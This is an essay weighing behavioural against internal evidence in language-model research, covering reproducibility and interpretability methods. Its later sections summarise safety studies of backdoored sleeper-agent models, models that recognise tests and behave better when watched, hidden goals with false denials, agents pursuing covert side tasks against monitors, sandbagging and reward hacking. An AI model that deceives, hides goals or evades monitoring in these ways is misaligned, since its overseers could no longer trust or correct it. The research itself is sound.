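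The failures do not show that the original figures were wrong. The translation paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They faced the same problem with GPT-3.5 in other studies. They also chose not to ask the original researchers for help, which kept the test independent but may have left some fixable code unused.

Most of the obstacles were not specific to language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had material too incomplete to use. Eight did not name the model, and only 29 reported its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The code that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run had missing scripts and unspecified software versions. The only obstacle specific to commercial language models was that the provider had withdrawn some of them. Conference reviewers had awarded 16 of the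 papers a badge for reusable materials, but half of them no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Even researchers who name the commercial model they tested may not know exactly which version it was, because its provider can update it under the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first test, the researchers asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

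In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested both versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Even when the March version appeared to work through the problem, it listed the possible factors and stated that none divided the number, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that its capabilities had declined.

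Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the combined test, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version still called almost every number composite, but the March version identified about 70% of the composites correctly, which looks better than guessing.

The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who checked only the last digit and called all the remaining numbers prime would score about 84% on the combined test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have taken this shortcut, but its score is no evidence that it did the full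 calculation.

Either way, GPT-4's behaviour changed between March and June. In March, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it did not follow the instruction. Its answers were about four characters long, and it scored 51% with or without the instruction. Two teams testing step-by-step prompting on "GPT-4" three months apart could have reached opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

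This dispute also shows that errors in behavioural research can be corrected quickly. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, and OpenAI still offered both versions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat the experiment and add the missing control. They thanked Chen's team for making this easy.

### Same prompt, different answer

Even when its version is fixed, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this, because the model should then always pick the most likely next token. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) write that hardware can still introduce variation in practice, and that some newer models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

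Open weights do not guarantee identical answers either. Many researchers use open-weight models through a routing service, which passes each request to one of several companies that host the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used one such service to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. They submitted every sentence 100 times to each of eight models, with the temperature at zero. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label every time. For five of the models, most of the variation was between answers from the same hosting company, so using only one company would not have solved the problem. When Higton and colleagues ran models on their own hardware, the labels were identical every time.

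The 26% may be less bad than it sounds, because a single different label in 100 made a sentence fail. If every answer had a 99% chance of matching the usual label, only about 37% of sentences would get the same label all 100 times. Variation that small may barely affect an average over thousands of sentences, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know how a model treats a particular sentence.

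Changes in wording can have much larger effects. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, found that small changes to the prompt or the scoring method could greatly change the same model's results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) describes an attempt to rerun earlier studies of gender bias in language models with their published code and data. The overall patterns held, but some results for particular models differed noticeably, and the measured bias shifted when the researchers altered the prompts. They could not repeat one study in full because its code loaded several models from the original team's computers.

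A result that depends on a prompt's wording can still be reproducible, but treating a score from one wording as a property of the model is a mistake. Behavioural researchers could report results across a range of wordings, much as Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how circuits vary across resampled prompts.

### What can a closed model show?

How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with closed models.

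The *versioning problem* is that a closed model may change without notice or disappear. Both versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023 are no longer available. The European Open Source AI Index points out that researchers want companies to keep old models available so that studies can be reproduced, but that this is against the companies' business interests.

The *credit assignment problem* arises because a commercial chatbot has other parts besides a language model, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the chatbot does arithmetic well, an outsider can't tell whether that ability comes from the model or from another part.

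The *information restriction problem* is that closed models usually return only text, while many behavioural tests, such as those for verb agreement, need probabilities. Asking a chatbot which of two sentences is grammatical is a different test, because it also requires the ability to answer questions about grammar, so models with more training in answering questions have an advantage.

Michaelov and colleagues then judge which research goals a closed model can serve. It is good enough to prove that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. It is sufficient "only in principle" for evaluating a model's behaviour, because someone would first have to solve the versioning problem. Comparing models would also require solving credit assignment, and explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs would require solving all three problems.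 A closed model is not sufficient at all for mechanistic work.

Open weights are enough for all these goals except some mechanistic work, which also requires the training data or training code.

To solve the versioning problem, a provider would have to let users select an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period and give trustworthy assurances that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. They therefore consider closed models currently unsuitable for most behavioural research, and advise researchers to use open-weight models whenever possible.

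They make an exception for studies of commercial products. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, and a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT harms its users has to test ChatGPT. The finding describes the product at the time of the test, like the result of an opinion poll. Repeated observations can still support a broader claim. If the same effect appears in several companies' models over several years, it is unlikely to come from one hidden update, even if nobody can rerun the experiments exactly.

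#### A checklist for reporting

Psychologists who use language models have reached similar conclusions. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) want their field to prioritise open models and standardise how it reports its methods.

Feuerriegel and colleagues propose such a standard in GUIDE-LLM, a checklist of 14 items for research in behavioural and social science. It asks researchers to state:

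- what they used the model for, and how far they automated the work (two items)
- the exact model and date, how they accessed it, its settings, any customisation and whether it remembered earlier sessions (five items)
- the exact prompts and any system-wide instructions (two items)
- how they handled personal data (one item)
- how people checked the outputs, and how the researchers processed them afterwards (two items)
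- whether they have shared their code (one item)
- any funding or competing interests (one item)

The checklist's items were chosen by polling experts in two rounds, with 68 people in the first and 80 in the second. The final version contains the items that more than two thirds of the second group supported. Some of the experts were also among its authors.

GUIDE-LLM would have prevented some of the trouble that Angermeir and colleagues had, such as unnamed models and unreported temperatures. But researchers still can't rerun a study on a model that a company has withdrawn. GUIDE-LLM also mainly promotes transparency. Comparing the result with other models and considering whether the model had seen the test questions during training are only optional, because they did not win enough votes. Researchers could therefore complete all 14 items and still report an effect that exists only in one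 model with one prompt.

### Behavioural and internal studies compared

Transparency is easier in behavioural work because prompts and answers are text that anyone can read and that takes up little space, while saved activations can take up terabytes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, comes with its code and stored measurements, so others can regenerate every table without running a model. The researchers treat the stored data as the reference because the closed models they tested will change. Even so, more than half of the software-engineering papers lacked usable code or data, and Bai and colleagues found missing code in mechanistic projects too.

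Whether a study is reproducible depends more on which model it used than on whether the researcher looked inside it. Outsiders can study internals only in open-weight models, so their work avoids the versioning problem and published work on internals is easier to rerun, on average, than it would be if they could also study closed models. Behavioural researchers can avoid the problem too, by running open-weight models on their own hardware, but many choose closed ones. When a model is closed, behavioural studies are easier for outsiders to check than studies of its internals, because outsiders can at least put new questions to the model while it is available.

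Behavioural studies are more replicable because they involve fewer choices that might change the result. Researchers running them choose prompts, settings and a scoring method. Researchers who search for circuits make most of those choices too, since they usually judge a circuit by the model's outputs, and they also choose a type of ablation, a way of averaging and a cut-off. With an SAE, the random seed also affects the result. But a study with fewer choices can still give unstable results, as the prompting studies show.

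Behavioural studies also make it easier to test whether a finding generalises. Researchers can ask any model the same question about prime numbers, but an attention head found in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. Behavioural findings can still fail to generalise, as those about step-by-step prompting did, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

#### Cost and sample size

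The clearest advantage of behavioural work is that other people can check it cheaply and easily. Angermeir and colleagues reran five studies. Four cost about $30 to $40 each for 30 repetitions, and the fifth cost about $450 for 15. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, also argue that language is a model's native interface, and that prompting first revealed nearly every major ability that people attribute to language models.

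Low cost also makes large samples possible. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) reports how sixty models respond when a user pressures them, which would be a very large sample for a study of circuits. The researchers had noticed patterns that seemed to distinguish one company's models from another's, and they registered predictions before testing them on new scenes. All three predictions about Anthropic's models held. For instance, these models expressed empathy in 78% of conversations, compared with 49% across the panel. One prediction about Google's models held, and another concerned a behaviour too rare to test.

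A larger sample helps only if it includes more of whatever the claim is about. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines simulations in which language models play the participants in social experiments. Whether the simulations reproduced the human results depended on the model and on small changes in the instructions, but not on the number of simulated people. Similarly, Meta's models in *Conduct Under Pressure* wrote notes more often than the others, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077) because the study included only four Meta models.

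## What can internal evidence settle that behaviour cannot?

The main argument for studying a neural network's internals, despite the objections, is that some questions are about the mechanism, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Behavioural studies are usually cheaper than internal ones and easier for outsiders to check, so researchers would lose nothing by relying on them alone if they could answer every question about a network.

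### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a good conversation without thinking. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

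Nobody could build this machine, because its table would be too large. If a person could choose from just 100 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, conversations. A defender of behavioural testing can therefore say that good conversation is excellent evidence against a stored table. This is right in practice, but it relies on an internal fact, that the machine being tested is too small to hold the table.

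Memorised test answers are a real problem for behavioural studies. Language models learn from much of the web, so they may have seen a test's questions and answers before taking it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. More behavioural testing can expose this, because a model that has memorised the answers will do worse on new questions. It is harder to tell from behaviour which of two mechanisms a model uses when nobody tries the inputs on which they would differ.

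Those inputs can be difficult to guess. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and others (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. Later researchers trained linear probes that detected from the activations whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Such a probe could flag the behaviour while people are using the model, but only when an input triggers it.

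### Models that recognise a test

The problem is worse if the behaviour appears only when the model is not being tested. Many current language models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The term implies that the model processes the two kinds of prompt differently, not necessarily that it is conscious.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of it in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that these rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). The model might be honest everywhere, or only when a prompt looks like a test. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Companies can also look for misbehaviour in real use, but it may have done harm before they find it.

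Anthropic could also weaken the model's internal recognition that it was being tested and rerun the tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes doing this with honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and with longer audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

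Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the company's report that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests. Alternatively, the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real requests. Mowshowitz thinks finding out which interpretation is right should not be very difficult.

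A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 says that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Outsiders can't repeat any of these experiments on Claude.

### What does the intervention change?

Experiments of this kind rely on the assumption that the intervention changes a model's behaviour by weakening its recognition that it is being tested, but the altered activations might also affect the behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, using QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

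They collected reasoning in which the model had written that it was being tested. For each neuron, they compared its average activation in those sentences with its average in the rest of the same texts:

d = (average in test sentences − average elsewhere) / standard deviation

They then took the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences in either direction and held each at its average activation on the other sentences. In QwQ and three versions of another model, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers had mentioned a test, depending on the model, and this change reduced the share to at most 1.4% in each. Altering random neurons had little effect.

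QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention. The obvious explanation is that it no longer noticed the test and so stopped behaving well. However, refusals also fell in answers that did not mention a test, and the loss of such remarks explained only 4–10% of the overall decrease. Feng and colleagues found that the neurons' outputs lay partly along a direction in the activations that is linked to refusal. They therefore repeated the intervention but left that direction alone:

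Δ′ = Δ − (Δ·r)r

Here Δ is the change the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The model still almost never mentioned a test, but about half of the lost refusals came back. So about half of the apparent effect of test recognition came from weakening refusal directly. The other half might come from recognition that the model does not put into words, or from further overlap.

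Feng and colleagues also tried to measure whether the model recognised tests without saying so, using a probe that separated test texts from deployment texts with an AUROC of 0.814. When they altered 30,000 neurons, the probe's score on prompts, before the model had written anything, fell by 1.98. Altering the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with test recognition.

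Choosing the right comparison for an experiment on a model's internals is difficult. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a direction for test recognition changed the results of three tasks, while shifting them along random directions did not. This rules out general damage to the model as the cause, but it doesn't show that the direction was specific to tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used a stricter comparison on GPT-OSS-20b. Strengthening features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised test recognition about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming and test recognition had a special connection.

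Internal measurements reveal things that a model's answers miss. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, rewriting the prompts stopped models from correctly saying whether they were being tested, yet a probe trained on the original prompts still separated test prompts from non-test prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can represent the difference between tests and ordinary use while rarely mentioning it. It adds that neither measuring the representation nor counting the mentions shows how much the difference affects the model's outputs.

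To check whether a probe detects a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested, researchers need a model in which they know when that recognition occurs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a meaningless marker whenever it treats a prompt as a test, and never to mention the test in words. Researchers can then compare a probe's output with the marker. But training a model to print the marker may change how it represents tests, so a probe that works on this model might fail on one without that training.

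### The same denial from two models

Lying seems an even clearer case for internal evidence, because a true statement and a lie can use the same words. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, but nobody could tell which from the denials alone.

The team defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They counted a model as believing something if the conversation contained clear evidence for it, if the model said it once the pressure to say otherwise was removed, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations, nearly all of which a reader could label from the text, and then tested the method on eight models with hidden goals. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just over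 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. Cooney and others had earlier found probes ineffective on seven of these models, so the failure of one probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

Behavioural evidence did just as well here. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much more probable "No" was than "Yes". This method uses only the model's outputs, and its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe. The test also included only lies that a monitor had already detected by reading the model's written reasoning, which the team then hid from the probes. The identical denials show that one answer may not be enough to detect a lie, but further questions, or the rest of what the model wrote, may be.

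One of the eight models had been trained to recommend an invented company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to people using a free version. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, at a setting that gave false alarms on 2% of honest answers. With free users, it caught only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, an auditor using a probe still has to find the situation in which the goal becomes active, just as an auditor asking questions does.

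### Probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared how well the two approaches catch AI agents that secretly work on a forbidden side task. The probes read the agent's activations, while the monitors were language models that read its actions. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of scenarios and 0.980 in the other, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors.

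These scores are close, but the difference can be larger at the settings people would use. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps after the side task began than the main rival monitor did, and it cost far less to run. However, the monitors were not allowed to read the agent's reasoning, although Hollinsworth and colleagues say the most powerful monitors do. Companies' filters also blocked many requests to commercial models, which may have made text monitoring look weaker than it is.

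Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Parrack and others (2025) measured how much a probe adds to a monitor that reads only text. Hollinsworth and colleagues list this work among the studies in which probes did at least as well.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Unlike a monitor, an auditor may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier contests in which human teams searched for something the organisers had planted in a model. In the contest run by Marks and others (2025), three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. The teams' access to the training data also differed, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped. In the other contest, run by Jordan Taylor and others, behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did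 badly on tests.

Contests between human teams are hard to repeat because people can't search again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as making up citations or favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. In each condition, the agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table gives the overall success rate for several tools.

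| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Continuing text outside the chat format, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with varied prompts | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

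Internal tools helped on the easiest models, where the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confession, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Altering activations to make the models more honest hurt the agent's performance because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

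There were exceptions. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it noticed features about regulation, asked more questions on the subject and found the bias in 8 runs. But with two of the behavioural tools, it found the bias in 15. In another case, none of the internal tools helped the agent discover that a model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work there, which led the agent to the answer.

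The contest measured how well an agent used each tool, not everything the tool could reveal. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions. The best behavioural tools also used varied prompts written by a second language model. Without that model, they did no better than chat. The SAE used activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and prompts designed for each investigation might have narrowed the gap.

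Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Their results are still a serious problem for the claim that access to internals improves audits in general.

### The case for putting behaviour first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current internal methods are too fragile to show that a language model has beliefs, desires or intentions. They object to the common practice of listing what a belief must do and then looking for an internal representation that does it. On one such list, a belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, appear across different topics and guide what the model does.

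Researchers have trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones. An early probe failed on sentences containing "not", though later ones did better. Friedman and Duede point out that even a successful probe might be detecting some other property that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they doubt current probes can detect. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while what a person accepts can change with the practical stakes. To tell which state someone is in, we change the evidence or the stakes and observe what they do.

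Friedman and Duede find a similar problem with intentions. In Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhyming couplets, the model activates features for possible rhymes before it writes the line. A rhyme that the model doesn't use can also influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence against the kind of commitment that an intention involves. Friedman and Duede reply that people also leave room for a plan B while they carry out plan A. The measurement fits both interpretations, and they think choosing between them requires observation in a wider range of situations.

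They propose that researchers start with behaviour, varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and subjecting each hypothesis to severe tests, which it would almost certainly fail if it were false. For example, Geng and others (2025) asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted, which is useful to know whether or not the models have beliefs.

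Friedman and Duede also draw on a dispute in neuroscience. Researchers studying electric fish used to apply electrical signals to the whole animal. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede do not want internal research to stop, and they admit that a behavioural result from one situation may not hold in another. Their argument is convincing against inferring a belief from a single probe, but weaker against internal measurement in general, because a researcher could change the stakes and read the probe each time. They partly concede this by saying that designing suitable data for such a test is a research task in itself.

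Test recognition is a difficulty for Friedman and Duede's own proposal, because a safety test isn't severe if an unsafe model would recognise it and pass. Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes 90% of the time. A pass then raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Suppressing test recognition could make the test more severe, but only if the intervention doesn't also weaken refusal directly. Friedman and Duede mention that models may behave differently when they detect observation, but don't say how behavioural studies should deal with this.

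Companies already make the sort of claim that Friedman and Duede question. Anthropic's system card for its Mythos 5 model, *Claude Fable 5*, says internal analyses indicate that when the model takes some reckless actions, it is "aware" that they are transgressive. To meet their standard, Anthropic would have to rule out other explanations, for example that the model only represents how people usually describe such actions.

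### Why each kind of evidence needs the other

Iwan Williams has also defended mechanistic research more generally. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call the opposition between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". They accept that many algorithms can perform the same task, so success at the task doesn't reveal which one a model uses. But they think mechanistic researchers have underestimated how much behaviour can help identify that algorithm.

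Philosophers of biology and neuroscience describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities that together produce some phenomenon. Researchers therefore have to identify the phenomenon before they can look for its mechanism, and they can do this through careful behavioural work. Behaviour can also rule out candidate mechanisms, because algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary questions may differ in how they handle unusual inputs, in their patterns of failure or in other "signatures". Pythia's trouble with verbs after an intervening noun is one such signature.

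Williams and colleagues also argue that there need not be one correct way to divide a network into parts. In their view, the best division depends on whether someone wants to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception, just as biologists may study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to explain.

Both groups of philosophers want researchers to combine the approaches, and they differ mainly over which should lead. Friedman and Duede expect internal work to supply less than half of the explanation. The study by Feng and colleagues gives some support to the more equal partnership that Williams and colleagues describe. Feng and colleagues chose neurons based on what the model had written, altered them directly, and judged the effect by whether the model refused. They needed activations to show that test recognition and refusal shared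 neurons, and outputs to show that this affected the model's behaviour.

### Which questions need which evidence?

The table sorts some common questions by the evidence they need.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| How often does the model make a certain kind of mistake? | Behaviour |
| Can the model do a certain task at all? | Behaviour (one clear success is enough) |
| Do the activations contain information that the model never reports? | Internals |
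| Which parts of the network produce a behaviour? | Both |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | Both |
| Does the model have a particular belief or intention? | Both, if the question has an answer |

Lie detection can belong in more than one row. Behaviour may be enough if an investigator can ask further questions or read the model's reasoning. A probe is more useful when the investigator has only one answer or has to check thousands of actions with little compute.

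Showing that a capability or hidden goal is absent is harder than any of these. Barez and colleagues say this requires mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Internal methods can't yet confirm absence either. An SAE misses some features that another training run would find, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe gave almost no sign of the Bird Labs goal when the model was talking to free users.
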